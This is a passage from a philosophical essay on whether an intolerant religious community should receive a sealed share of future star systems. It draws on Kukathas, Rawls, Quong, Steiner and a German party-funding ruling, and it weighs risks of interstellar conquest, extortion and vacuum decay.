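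Kukathas's reply also supports a sealed share much less than it supports the Federation. In the Federation, a community has no right to keep its members. Outsiders may take in anyone who escapes, and nobody has to send them back. A seal that stops people from crossing would need an enforcer to turn refugees away, using force against people who had attacked nobody. Kukathas says that no power should be a final court of appeal from which dissent is impossible, and for people who can't leave, the Observance's judges would be such a court. So his argument supports allotting the share without a test and keeping armies out of it, but not stopping people from leaving.

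### The test that remains

All of these writers rely on some test. Kukathas allows force in self-defence, and his starting principle forbids threats as well as attacks. Nozick's state stops communities from attacking one another, and so does Alexander's army. Scanlon says that preventing intolerant people from acting on their beliefs is not itself intolerant, because the rights of those they would persecute require it. Carlsmith says that liberalism will need "hard power" against agents who refuse to respect others' boundaries.

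This test concerns what a holder does to other shares. It would not permit force against the Observance as long as the Observance left other shares alone, but it would permit force against the free republic once the republic sent a fleet to liberate people in another share. A holder's doctrine could count as evidence of what it intends, but holding that doctrine would not be an offence.

The test is hard to apply because, although a threat counts as aggression, it is unclear whether building a very large fleet counts as a threat. Kukathas does not allow would-be rescuers to force their way into a community to look for captives. If the same rule covers weapons, the nine could not inspect the Observance's shipyards. They would have to judge from outside, and if the seal were complete, they could see almost nothing.

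The groups would also need someone to decide whether an attack had happened, which brings back Kukathas's worry about the court. This court would have less power, since it could not interfere with a holder's internal law. But if a guilty holder forfeited its share to the other nine, each of them would still gain 1.1 units from a conviction. The groups could remove the temptation to convict by agreeing in advance that nobody may profit from a conviction.

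The meaning of "aggression" could stretch too. Alexander starts with invasion, then adds carbon emissions and unwanted broadcasts, with a sensible reason at each step. By the third step, UniGov may stop a missionary with a radio transmitter, although Nozick's framework was supposed to allow missionaries. If the ten groups limited the word to force and threats of force, they would leave the missionary alone, but they would also have no grounds to stop a holder that harmed its neighbours by other means.

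## Refusal: giving a share is more than tolerating

Defenders of non-interference ask what outsiders may do about groups that already have their islands. The ten groups are instead deciding how to divide star systems that nobody holds yet. Unless the Observance is strong enough to take 10 units for itself, it will get them only if the others agree. Someone could therefore accept everything Kukathas says about leaving people alone and still vote against the share.

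No published work seems to argue that giving a doctrine a sealed share goes beyond tolerating it, so the argument here draws on work about states and citizens. A town that could shut down a strict church tolerates it by letting it hold services. Suppose the town also buys the church a building with a cellar, knowing that the elders plan to lock members who try to leave in it. The town has then done more than tolerate the church, because the elders could not have used the cellar without the town's help.

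Giving the Observance a sealed share looks more like buying the cellar, because the nine would provide its rulers with the means to build courts and prisons and promise that nobody will help the prisoners. Refusing to do this doesn't suppress the Observance's religion, since its members could still worship and preach as a congregation in one of the other shares.

The usual arguments for toleration have little bearing on whether to give intolerant doctrines their own share of future resources. In Cato Unbound's *Toleration and Fundamentalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that a just state should extend religious freedom to fundamentalists because suppressing belief nearly always does far more harm than good. Persecution needs informers and prisons, and it makes people lie about what they believe. Refusing to give a doctrine a share causes none of these harms.

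### What Germany requires before it cuts off a party's money

German law treats tolerating a party and funding it as separate matters. Parties qualify for public money if they win at least 0.5% of the vote in a federal or European election, or 1% in a state election. In January 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously excluded Die Heimat, a far-right party formerly called the NPD, from this money for six years. The party remained legal and could still recruit, campaign and stand for election. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, called it absurd to give state money to parties that reject the constitution, in the Bavarian government press release *Herrmann begrüßt Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2024).

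The court needed less evidence of danger to exclude the party from state funding than it would have needed to ban it. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), an official summary of the judgment, the conditions for the two measures are largely the same. Both require that the party be working in a significant and planned way to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Only a ban also requires specific and weighty signs that the party could succeed. The same court declined to ban this party in 2017 because those signs were lacking.

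So it didn't matter that Die Heimat was tiny, with 3,199 members at the end of 2020 and 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election. Its vote share was too small to qualify for the money anyway, but the court excluded the party as a precaution. Hostile opinions alone were not enough for exclusion, because a party must go beyond professing its aims to fighting for them. The court found that Die Heimat had done so, citing its nationwide organisation, regular election campaigns, recruitment on social media and ties to other extremists.

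If the nine adopted this standard, they could refuse the Observance a share without showing that it could ever defeat them. They would still need to find that it was acting against equal liberty, not just preaching against it. Its punishment of apostates would probably count as acting against it, but its belief that outsiders ought to live under its law would not count until it began to act on that belief.

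The judgment treats withholding money as a serious matter. The court accepted that the exclusion treats parties unequally, and German legislators had to amend the constitution in 2017 to make it possible. The Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ausschluss der Partei Die Heimat (vormals NPD) von der Parteienfinanzierung* (2024), a briefing by a state parliament's research service, reports that the court considered the effect on a party's ability to compete about as serious as that of a ban. The court therefore required equally strict procedures. For example, the state may not keep informers in the party's leadership during the case. Rawls also treats public money as more than a favour, since he lists the public financing of elections among the things a deliberative democracy needs.

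The court justified the unequal treatment by holding that the constitution guarantees equal opportunity only to parties that respect basic democratic principles. This resembles Rawls's rule that people can't complain of treatment they would inflict on others. But in Germany, the two houses of parliament and the government had to apply to a court for the exclusion. Rival parties that would gain from it control those bodies, but they don't decide the case. This separation matters more when the party facing exclusion is larger. *Mehr als Lex NPD* (2025), a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the same provision could be used against a party like Alternative for Germany, which came second in the 2025 federal election. If the nine refused the Observance a share, they would be both seeking the exclusion and deciding on it.

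### Withholding what nobody owns

The comparison with party funding has a more basic weakness. A state that stops funding a party keeps money it has already collected from taxpayers, and the party can live on donations. But nobody holds the distant star systems yet. If the nine refuse the Observance its 10 units, they are taking the units for themselves, or at least stopping the Observance from settling them, and they may need force to do it.

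John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a person may come to own unclaimed things by working on them, provided that "enough, and as good" is left for others. The Observance would leave nine tenths of everything. On Locke's view, it could settle its 10 units, and anyone who blocked its ships would be the aggressor.

Jeremy Waldron's 1991 essay on homelessness adds a reason to think the deprivation is severe. Every action has to happen somewhere, so someone who has no right to be anywhere isn't free to do anything. Once every star system has a holder, people without a share can live only where some holder lets them. For members of the Observance, this would be much worse than losing a subsidy, even if all nine holders were kind.

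This seems to defeat the simplest case for refusal. Anyone who calls the share a gift must first show that the nine had a right to give it or keep it. But the reply applies only to the star systems. The other groups have to create the seal, and by agreeing to it they promise to ignore appeals for help and perhaps to send refugees back. An opponent of the share can therefore stop calling the star systems a gift and still object to supplying the seal.

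The reply also supports the apostates. If the 10 units belonged to nobody, the rulers of the Observance didn't own them any more than the people they punish did. A division that gives the rulers control of all 10 units deprives the apostates too.

### Fair shares for people with bad ideas

Rawls gives the best-known reason for not checking people's beliefs before giving them resources. In *A Theory of Justice* he measures people's shares in "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which people want whatever else they want. A just society ensures these are distributed fairly and does not rank the ways of life people use them for. In his 1997 essay on public reason, he says that every reasonable liberal view includes measures to ensure that all citizens have "adequate all-purpose means to make effective use of their freedoms".

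On this view, a liberal state would not cut the pension of a woman who thinks that apostates belong in prison. It would not ask what she thinks about apostates at all. If star systems are like pensions, the nine should not ask the members of the Observance either, and refusing them everything because of their creed would be unjust. (Rawls was discussing what citizens produce by cooperating, so applying this to unclaimed star systems extends his argument.)

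But Rawls lets people use their shares only for plans of life that don't violate the demands of justice. He says that someone who enjoys seeing others have less liberty has no claim at all to that enjoyment. The woman's claim to her pension doesn't give her a claim to a prison for apostates, even if she offers to pay for it out of her pension.

Rawls also gives fair shares to persons, but he promises much less to whole societies. The political theorist Charles Beitz had proposed that other peoples compensate those with few natural resources. In *The Law of Peoples* Rawls rejects the idea because he thinks a society's fortunes depend mainly on its political culture. He asks only that richer peoples help a struggling society until it can govern itself. If the Observance appeals to Rawls for an equal share *as a people*, it will get little support, but its members, including apostates, can appeal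 to him as individuals.

### What unreasonable citizens keep

In *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Quong works out where that limit falls. By "unreasonable" he means people who reject the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. He argues that they keep the ordinary rights of citizenship, such as voting, owning property, worshipping and calling the police, but have no right to pursue unreasonable aims, even by means that would otherwise be protected.

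In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, Quong says he thinks neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares this to stealing people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter. The marchers can't cite freedom of speech in their defence, because that freedom is part of a system of fair cooperation between equals, and the marchers oppose that system.

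Quong still accepts that people have a right to do wrong. A man who spends his inheritance on gambling and ignores his lonely brother may be acting badly, but other people may not take the money away to stop him, because he is using his own fair share and doesn't deny that his brother is his equal. Quong's view also doesn't require a state to ban every neo-Nazi march. If marchers have no right to march, a ban does not wrong them, but it might still be unwise because the police would abuse it or the marchers would become martyrs.

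Quong also tells Marshall that liberals owe a justification of their laws only to reasonable people. The nine therefore need not find terms that the Observance's rulers would accept on the basis of their own beliefs. Because the Observance is not decent, it does not get the milder answer that Porter reads Rawls as giving to a decent people.

Quong's view supports a partial refusal. The members keep their claim to homes, food and places of worship, but nobody in the Observance can claim resources *for* punishing apostates. However, the same units serve both purposes. Suppose the rulers need 0.01 of their 10 units for courts and prisons. If the nine held back 0.01 units, the rulers would take the same amount out of some other budget. To prevent the punishments by limiting resources, the nine would have to make the whole Observance desperately poor, including the apostates. Limiting what the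 rulers may do would work better, but a seal prevents anybody from enforcing such limits.

Hillel Steiner accepts much of Quong's conclusion but rejects the reason for it. In the abstract of *Unreasonableness and Rights*, he argues that when a state may prohibit unreasonable conduct, it may do so because the conduct violates other people's just rights, not because it is unreasonable. Political liberalism therefore presupposes a theory of distributive justice. Quong's own comparison with theft illustrates this, because nobody can call something theft without knowing who owned it.

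If unreasonableness were grounds for refusing a share, the other nine groups could refuse the Observance because of its teaching. If Steiner is right, they must first decide who has a just claim to the units, and they can't use the teaching to decide it. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner argues that all persons have an equal claim to the value of natural resources. That would give each member of the Observance as much as anyone else. It would also give the apostates a complaint that doesn't depend on calling anyone unreasonable, since the rulers would be using what is partly theirs to imprison them.

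### Because people believe it, or because it might be true

All of these arguments start from the fact that people in the Observance need somewhere to live. One could also give the doctrine a share because it might be correct. The ten groups disagree about how to live, so at most one can be entirely right, and a cautious planner might give each view some of the universe in case that view is right.

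Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant give a precise version of this idea in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They define *Proportionality* as the view that someone who thinks a moral theory is x% likely to be true should use x% of their resources as that theory recommends. Their example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One theory she finds plausible recommends buying deworming pills for distant children, and another recommends supporting local soup kitchens. It seems natural for her to split the money in proportion to how likely she thinks each theory is to be true. They report that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in line with this view.

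The two grounds can lead to very different divisions. Suppose the ten groups have 1,000 members each, 10,000 people in all. If the planner divides the units equally among people, everyone gets 0.01 and the Observance gets 10 in total. If the planner divides them by credence, and thinks the Observance's law has a 1% chance of being right, the Observance gets 1. Now suppose that 1,000 people from the other groups convert. The first method gives the Observance 20 units, while the second still gives it 1, unless the planner takes the conversions as evidence that the law is right.

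The planner is a simplification, since the ten groups decide the division themselves and each is confident in its own view. They could average their credences. If the Observance is certain of its law and the other nine give it no chance, the average is one tenth, and the Observance gets 10 units. But this gives the doctrine a tenth only because a tenth of the people hold it, regardless of how likely it is to be true.

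Kaczmarek and his co-authors don't think Proportionality is right as it stands, and two of their objections bear on the Observance. In one case, a person could stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man, George, in front of it. The person has 10% credence in a theory that says to push and 90% in a theory that says pushing would violate George's rights. The choice can't be divided between the theories, so Proportionality gives no guidance, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think the person should leave him alone. Whether to imprison a particular apostate is also a choice that can't be divided, even though star systems can be, like Jane's fortune. A planner who is 90% sure that imprisoning her would violate her rights should not arrange for it to happen, even in a tenth of the universe.

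In the other case, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people wrongs them. She gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two donations cancel out, although both theories agree that bed nets against malaria would have done some good. The Observance's doctrine would cause the same problem on a larger scale, because it recommends bringing everyone under its law. If a tenth of the resources were used as it recommends, some would go to conquest, and part of the other nine tenths would go to defence. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose treating the theories as if each had a representative who bargains with the others. A representative of the Observance might well give up conquest in return for being left alone, so this proposal leads back to something like a sealed share. Bargaining protects the apostates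 only if another theory's representative speaks for them.

Even a repaired version would not be an argument from toleration. Arneson defends religious freedom for fundamentalists, but he says it has nothing to do with how credible their doctrines are, and he plainly finds them not credible at all. Rawls's citizens also leave a sect alone for its members' sake, without asking how likely it is to be right.

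John Stuart Mill is a partial exception. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argues that people should never silence an opinion, because it may be true and those who silence it could be wrong. This argument connects toleration to possible truth, but it supports only giving the opinion a hearing, and it works only if other people can listen and answer. Mill also wanted different "experiments of living" so that people could learn from the results. Outsiders could not learn from a sealed share because they could not see its results.

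The cases also differ in who could complain. Proportionality is advice to people like Jane about how to use their own money. If she ignores it, she may be acting irrationally, but she doesn't wrong the theory behind the soup kitchens, because a theory can't be wronged. The Observance's law can't be wronged either. If the law gets no units, the only people who could be wronged are those who wanted to live by it.

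### Whose share is it?

If the claim belongs to people, each of the Observance's 1,000 members has a claim to 0.01 units. If ten of them are its rulers, those ten can claim 0.1 units between them, but a sealed share would put all 10 units under their control. Nothing in Rawls, Quong or Steiner entitles them to the other 9.9 units because of their office or doctrine.

The rulers could get the resources from the members. A religious community needs common land and buildings, and nobody can practise a communal faith alone on 0.01 units. If 950 members pool their portions and 50 refuse, the community has 9.5 units, and the 50 can take their half unit elsewhere. The rulers would then hold the resources somewhat like trustees, on behalf of people who chose to contribute.

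Courts have faced, on a small scale, the question of what happens when a contributor changes her mind. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Hutterites expelled from their Manitoba colony for joining another church asked for a portion of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because, under the colony's rules, the property belonged to the community and members had no individual stake in it. The men could leave, but with almost nothing after years of work.

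Defenders of the Observance could say the same about its share. Adults sometimes give things away for good, as monks do when they take a vow of poverty, and a faith that asks for everything may not want refundable gifts. Liberals seem to have little reason to forbid this if the givers knew what they were doing. But people can give away only what is theirs. The first 1,000 settlers can give up their own 10 units, or the 9.5 that the willing ones contribute, but their grandchildren have agreed to nothing. If later generations also have claims to fair shares, the settlers had no right to give those shares away, and the rulers would have to let each new adult choose between contributing a portion and leaving with it.

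## How a sealed share could endanger the others

Suppose the nine give the Observance its 10 sealed units. The seal forbids it to act on the other shares, but this is only a clause in an agreement, and the Observance might break it and attack. It might also harm its neighbours without sending anything across the border, sometimes in ways that would not clearly break the agreement.

### Conquest

The danger an attack poses to the nine depends on whether war in space favours the attacker or the defender. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, uses the term *defence-dominance* for conditions in which holding territory takes much less effort and far fewer resources than capturing it. If star systems are that easy to hold, whoever gets them first could in principle keep them forever, and even a weak holder would be safe from a strong one. MacAskill admits that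 such periods have always ended in the past. Castles and trenches protected defenders until attackers found new weapons. He thinks a defence-dominant period could last once people have invented everything there is to invent, because no new weapon would then upset the balance.

The size of a military advantage matters as much as whether it favors attack or defense. In two invented cases, strength in war is the number of units a holder commits to fighting. An attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win in the first case, but only half in the second.

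| | Attacker needs three times the defender's strength | Attacker needs half the defender's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed to take a neighbour that fights with all 10 of its units | 30 | 5 |
| Units needed to take all nine when they fight together | 270 | 45 |
| Largest defence that the Observance's 10 units can beat | 3.3 | 20 |
| Units each of the nine must commit to a joint defence that holds | just over 0.37 | just over 2.2 |

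If attackers need three times the defender's strength, the Observance can't take a neighbour that puts all its resources into defence. To beat all nine if they did the same, it would need 270 units, and only 100 exist. But a neighbour that put only 3 of its 10 units into defence would fall to an Observance that put all 10 of its own into weapons. Under a mutual defence agreement, in which all the others meet an attack on any one share, the Observance could win only if each of the nine committed less than 4% of its resources.

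If an attacker can win with half the defenders' strength, the Observance could take any single neighbour with 5 units to spare, but would be far short of the 45 it needs against all nine. Its success would depend on whether the others came to help. Suppose they didn't, and each conquest added 10 units to its strength without losses. After one conquest, it would have 20 units and need 40 to beat the remaining eight together. After two, it would have 30 and need 35. After three, it would have 40 and need only 30, so the last six would lose even if they united. To stop it, the others would have to unite before the third neighbour fell.

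This second case endangers everyone, whatever they believe, because any holder could destroy another of equal size by striking first. Even a holder that wanted nothing from its neighbours might attack for fear that they were about to. When attackers need three times the defender's strength, equals gain nothing by going first, so a peaceful holder can safely wait.

A strong defensive advantage protects aggressors as well as their victims. With the three-to-one ratio, the others would need 30 units to overrun the Observance's 10, whether to punish an attack or to free the apostates. If the Observance ever held more than 25 units, the others could not dislodge it even if they used everything they had.

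### Would defenders really have the advantage?

The most detailed recent argument that they would comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Rob Wiblin presents it in a talk for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, about 2.5 million light years apart, whose inhabitants have developed every useful technology and can use the energy of every star. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light.

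The attackers could use lasers, fast projectiles or invasion fleets. A laser that combined the output of a whole galaxy could deliver around 10^35 watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing up the Earth takes about 10^32 joules, so the beam would do it in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but that doesn't match his own figures.) Nobody would see it coming, because the first light to arrive would be the attack. However, attackers 2.5 million light-years away would see the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that had changed course at random.

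Projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but they are slower than light. At nine tenths of light speed, one would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders could use lasers to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. Invasion fleets would do worst, because they have to slow down on arrival, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

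Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive, and that the attacker would use up far more resources than it could win. But to prepare, people would have to take their stars apart for fuel and live in billions of small habitats that kept changing direction.

An older essay, *Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that surprise attacks could reach every settled system from several directions, mainly by asteroids able to shatter planets. Defenders could not build fortifications or fall back and regroup, and incoming objects would be so hard to detect that defenders could not strike back. They might not even know whom to blame. That would be a serious problem for the nine, because a promise to retaliate together would do little to deter an attack if nobody could tell which share launched it.

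Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different defenders. Branwen imagines defenders who live on planets, while Wiblin imagines ones who have left planets and covered their galaxy with sensors. Wiblin agrees that a civilisation on planets, like ours, is extremely vulnerable. This is a problem for Nardo's plan, which puts the people with the most ordinary tastes on and around the Earth. They would be the easiest to hit, and the firewalls would keep them from knowing that any potential attackers existed.

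Wiblin says that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it should shrink when the two sides are close. If two holders occupied star systems 10 light years apart, a laser crew's information would be about 20 years out of date when the beam struck, instead of 5 million. A projectile at nine tenths of light speed would give the defenders about a year's warning. The ten groups would therefore be much safer if the units they held were galaxies rather than star systems, and safer if each group's territory were compact rather than scattered among the others'. But allies far enough apart to be safe from one another would also be too far apart to help in time, so a mutual defence agreement between galaxies could punish an attacker but would be unlikely to save the share under attack.

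None of this is direct evidence, since nobody has fought a war between star systems. The post *Space settlement and the time of perils* asks its readers whether interstellar death rays are even feasible. The arguments from physics make a defensive advantage between distant galaxies look fairly likely, but they are much less informative about neighbouring stars, or about the period of settlement, before anyone has built the sensors.

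### What an intolerant conqueror would have to do

Wiblin allows that one kind of attacker, which values destroying another civilisation for its own sake, might fight even at a loss. With the three-to-one ratio, a holder that used up 30 units to capture 10 would lose 20, so the war would make sense to it only if it valued ending its neighbour's way of life at more than 20 units. Wiblin adds that the rest of the universe would see such a war and might intervene, and that the attacker could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating.

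The Observance differs somewhat from this attacker because it wants its neighbours to live under its law. Lasers and projectiles can kill unbelievers, but they can't make anyone obey. To rule its neighbours, the Observance would have to land, occupy territory and run courts, which would require the invasion fleet, the weakest weapon Wiblin describes. Followers of a doctrine that only required unbelievers to be gone would have an easier task. Two equally intolerant doctrines may therefore differ greatly in how much physics helps their followers achieve their aims.

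Sealing the shares could also reduce the reasons for war. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that trade gives countries something to fight about, even if it also gives them a reason to keep the peace. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, presumably because they have hardly anything to do with each other. One theory is that barriers such as the Amazon have kept South America fairly peaceful partly by depriving its countries of reasons for war. But the Observance would have a reason to attack even without contact, because it believes that everyone ought to live under its law. A seal would do most to calm holders whose quarrels come from dealing with one another.

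### Extortion

A holder that could never win a war might still get its way by *extortion*, which means gaining concessions by threatening to bring about what the other party most wants to avoid. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides can agree that the deal makes the world no worse.

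The Observance could do this without leaving its own territory. The nine care about the apostates, so its rulers could threaten to imprison ten times as many apostates unless they receive another unit. The rulers would need something the nine care about, a way to communicate with them, and a reputation for carrying out threats. They would not need a fleet, and a defensive advantage would not help the nine.

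Threats of this kind can benefit the holder even when they usually fail. Suppose the holder gains 1 unit if the nine give way and loses 0.1 units by carrying out the threat if they don't. The threat is then worth making if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A holder that made many threats with a 10% chance of success would come out slightly ahead, and would carry out nine threats for every one that worked.

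Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats that holders carry out. On some moral views, bad things count for more than good things of the same size. On other views, some bad things may still take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Suppose holders spend 1 of every 100 units of resources on carrying out threats and 99 on good things, and a unit spent on harm does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total is 99 − 100, or −1, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. Even half a unit spent on harm would cancel about half the value of everything else.

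Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others, and so might lose most of their resources to people who were willing. They also doubt that the groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last if they did. Anyone who expects to gain from making threats has a reason to vote against such a system.

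Whether the seal prevents these threats depends on what it keeps out. A seal that stops only force wouldn't prevent them, because the Observance would be harming people inside its own share. A seal that blocks messages would be far more effective, because the Observance would have no reason to threaten neighbours who couldn't hear it. Making it impossible to transfer units after the division would also leave the Observance with much less to demand, although it could still demand that its neighbours stop criticising it.

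This conflicts with the advice that follows from Popper, to block force but let arguments through. The same open channel would let the Observance's rulers send threats. The nine could keep the channel and ban transfers, but they would lose the trade that might have made everyone richer. Even then, the rulers could make their threats before their share existed, while the groups were still negotiating the division. They could say, "Give us 20 units, or we will treat our apostates worse."

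Extortion doesn't require intolerance. Alice has nothing against Bob or his opinions and doesn't want him to live as she does. She only needs to care less about the animals than he does. A strict doctrine might even make extortion harder. If the Observance's rulers believed that God had fixed the right punishment for apostasy, they could not in good conscience offer to raise or lower it in exchange for concessions. A cynical ruler with no religion would be freer to bargain.

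The evidence for all this is theoretical and limited. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about it can make threats more likely.

### Messages, converts and trade

The Observance might also win people over. If the seal lets messages through, its missionaries could broadcast sermons to the other nine shares for as long as they liked.

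Winning willing converts is not a threat by the definitions used so far, but it could change the military balance. If three neighbours converted and joined forces with the Observance, it would command 40 units. If attackers need only half the defender's strength, it could then conquer the remaining six even if they fought together, just as if it had taken the three by force. If attackers need three times the defender's strength, it could not. How much the other nine should worry about conversion therefore depends a good deal on the physics of weapons.

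Some messages might persuade people without giving them reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some ideas could be so potent that merely considering one would make a person very likely to adopt it. Such ideas might also discourage any later change of mind. Deliberately sending one would bypass the hearers' judgement, much as a drug would, and it seems fair to call that an attack.

Blocking messages between shares might not be enough to protect against ideas that harm whoever learns them, though there is no evidence that such ideas exist. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Jordan Stone, who writes about risks to civilisations that span many stars, gives the example of a joke so funny that people die of it. Stone suggests keeping populations from communicating so that such an idea can't spread to all of them, but points out that separated civilisations might come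 up with it independently.

A more plausible worry is that converts could make themselves unable to leave. Forethought expects future people to be able to alter their own beliefs directly, and imagines a zealot who chooses to be unshakeably certain of his religion. If the Observance asked this of every convert, people could join after hearing an honest argument, but no argument could bring them back. Even if only 1% of a neighbour's unconverted members joined each century, about 63% of its members would belong to the Observance after 10,000 years, provided none ever left.

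The nine have reasons not to treat such conversions as a threat. Each convert would have chosen freely, at least the first time, and a government that stopped them would be deciding which beliefs its members may hold. The nine have better grounds for restricting permanent changes to people's minds, whichever doctrine the changes serve, than for restricting sermons. Calling persuasion a threat would also be against the nine's own interests, because the Observance's rulers could then say the same about any broadcast telling their members they had a right to leave, and could claim self-defence if they attacked the transmitter.

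Trade could give the Observance power over its neighbours even if it converted none of them. It could easily extort a neighbour that came to depend on it for energy by threatening to cut off supplies. It would only have to stop supplying energy to carry out the threat, so a rule against this would be hard to write.

### Accidents and experiments

Some dangers would spread beyond a sealed share whatever the agreement said. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that a galaxy full of independent civilisations is almost certain to produce a disaster that destroys them all, unless some very effective government prevents it. Each civilisation adds a chance of causing such a disaster, and the total risk grows over time.

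The clearest example is vacuum decay. Physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, an experiment with enough energy, perhaps that of a whole star, might tip a small region into a more stable state. That state would spread at the speed of light and change the laws of physics wherever it went. Nobody could block it or see it coming. Another example is an armed spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds.

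For a disaster like vacuum decay, the number of holders matters more than what they believe. Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. The same reasoning applies to ten holders. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per century of setting off the disaster. One holder would have about a 10% chance of doing so within 10,000 years, while the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 63%. Leaving out the Observance and dividing its units among the other nine would lower that only to 59%, assuming that the risk depends on the number of holders and not on their size.

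A doctrine would matter if it made its followers careless, or if they wanted the world to end and so might destroy it on purpose. But intolerance doesn't usually mean wanting that, and nothing in the Observance's teaching suggests it. Stone thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations came to agree on what matters, and notes that they would need to agree only not to run experiments that could destroy everything. The ten groups could probably manage that, since none of them could live under its religious law or build its utopia if the universe were destroyed.

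It would be hard to check that everyone kept the agreement. A seal that keeps inspectors out makes checking impossible, and this is the clearest case in which sealing a share makes the others less safe. Stone thinks that self-replicating craft might be easy to defend against unless someone released them in uninhabited space, where they could multiply before anyone noticed. A share that outsiders can't look into would hide them almost as well.

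Stone considers several remedies. The groups could limit how much any holder may own, so that none has enough energy to cause a disaster. If a disaster took 15 units of energy and each holder had 10, no holder could cause one alone. Two could do it together, but a complete seal would at least prevent them from combining. If a disaster took only the energy of a single star, the limit would be useless. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could watch the holders, but Stone says that this is in deep tension with free will, and the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Stone also quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of a monitoring system, built into every civilisation's machinery, that would look only for signs of a dangerous experiment and immediately delete all other data. A holder could accept this system without letting its neighbours inspect its courts and temples.

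It isn't clear that any of these disasters can happen. Stone puts the chance that they are real and could destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy at anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the day. A commenter under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks that most of them either could be defended against or rest on shaky physics. But we don't know how much this objection reduces the danger, and a single vacuum decay would be enough to destroy such a civilisation.

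### A share that others can't bear

Some people might count another group's share as a loss merely because it exists. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised this problem and thought it was the real difficulty in dividing the universe. Nardo replied that people with such views usually care about scale, so they would be more interested in distant galaxies than in the Earth. The commenter answered that some people already think wild nature is a horror and others think it is sacred, so somebody will lose out in any future.

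Nardo's reply works for disputes about the Earth but makes the problem worse elsewhere. Someone who hates the suffering of wild animals because there is so much of it will not feel better if others fill a galaxy with forests. The same goes for the nine and the apostates. They might put up with one small strict community among them, but 10 units could hold a vast number of prisons.

The Observance's prisons would not endanger the nine, however strongly the nine object to them. People can be worse off by their own standards without losing any liberty, safety or resources, as a vegetarian might be when a butcher opens next door. The nine are objecting to real suffering, which may justify using force to help the victims. But they should not claim to be defending themselves when they are rescuing other people.

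The distinction between offence and danger also protects the other nine shares. The Observance regards the freedom to abandon religion, which all nine allow, as a terrible wrong. If deep offence at a neighbour's way of life counted as danger, the Observance would have a right of self-defence against all nine.

The main danger comes from a holder that can't bear what its neighbours do, because it has a reason to attack them even if it would gain no territory. Wiblin makes an exception for this kind of attacker. It could be the Observance, but it could equally be a free republic that can't stop thinking about the apostates. A seal that blocks news might help people whose distress comes from hearing about the prisons, but it wouldn't help those who care whether the prisons exist, since they would know about the seal and could guess what it was hiding.

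The more the nine care about the apostates, the easier they also are to extort, because the Observance could demand more for treating the apostates better. If the nine stopped caring, the extortion would fail, but nobody would be left to speak up for the apostates.

### What depends on the doctrine

A holder's beliefs matter most to whether it would want to conquer its neighbours even at a loss. They also determine whether it sends missionaries and which of its neighbours' habits it can't bear. But whatever it believed, it would still need 30 units to overrun an equal, and if attackers had the advantage, even a tolerant holder might strike first out of fear. To extort the others, a holder needs only to know what they dread and to care about it less than they do. Any holder with enough energy could also destroy the whole arrangement by accident in an experiment.

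Screening holders by doctrine before the division would identify some dangerous ones and miss others. The closed order would never launch an invasion for its creed, but it could threaten its own members to extract resources from people who pity them. The free republic might pass a test for tolerance at home and then send a fleet to attack others. A holder with no creed, run by people who wanted more resources, could try everything on this list except preaching.

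Refusing the Observance its share would therefore remove one motive for war, but the other nine groups, each with a larger share, would still face most of the same dangers from one another. Limits on weapons, a ban on giving in to threats and narrow inspections for dangerous experiments would address those dangers. These rules would have to bind all ten groups, including those nobody considers intolerant.

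## How much evidence of danger is enough, and when to act on it

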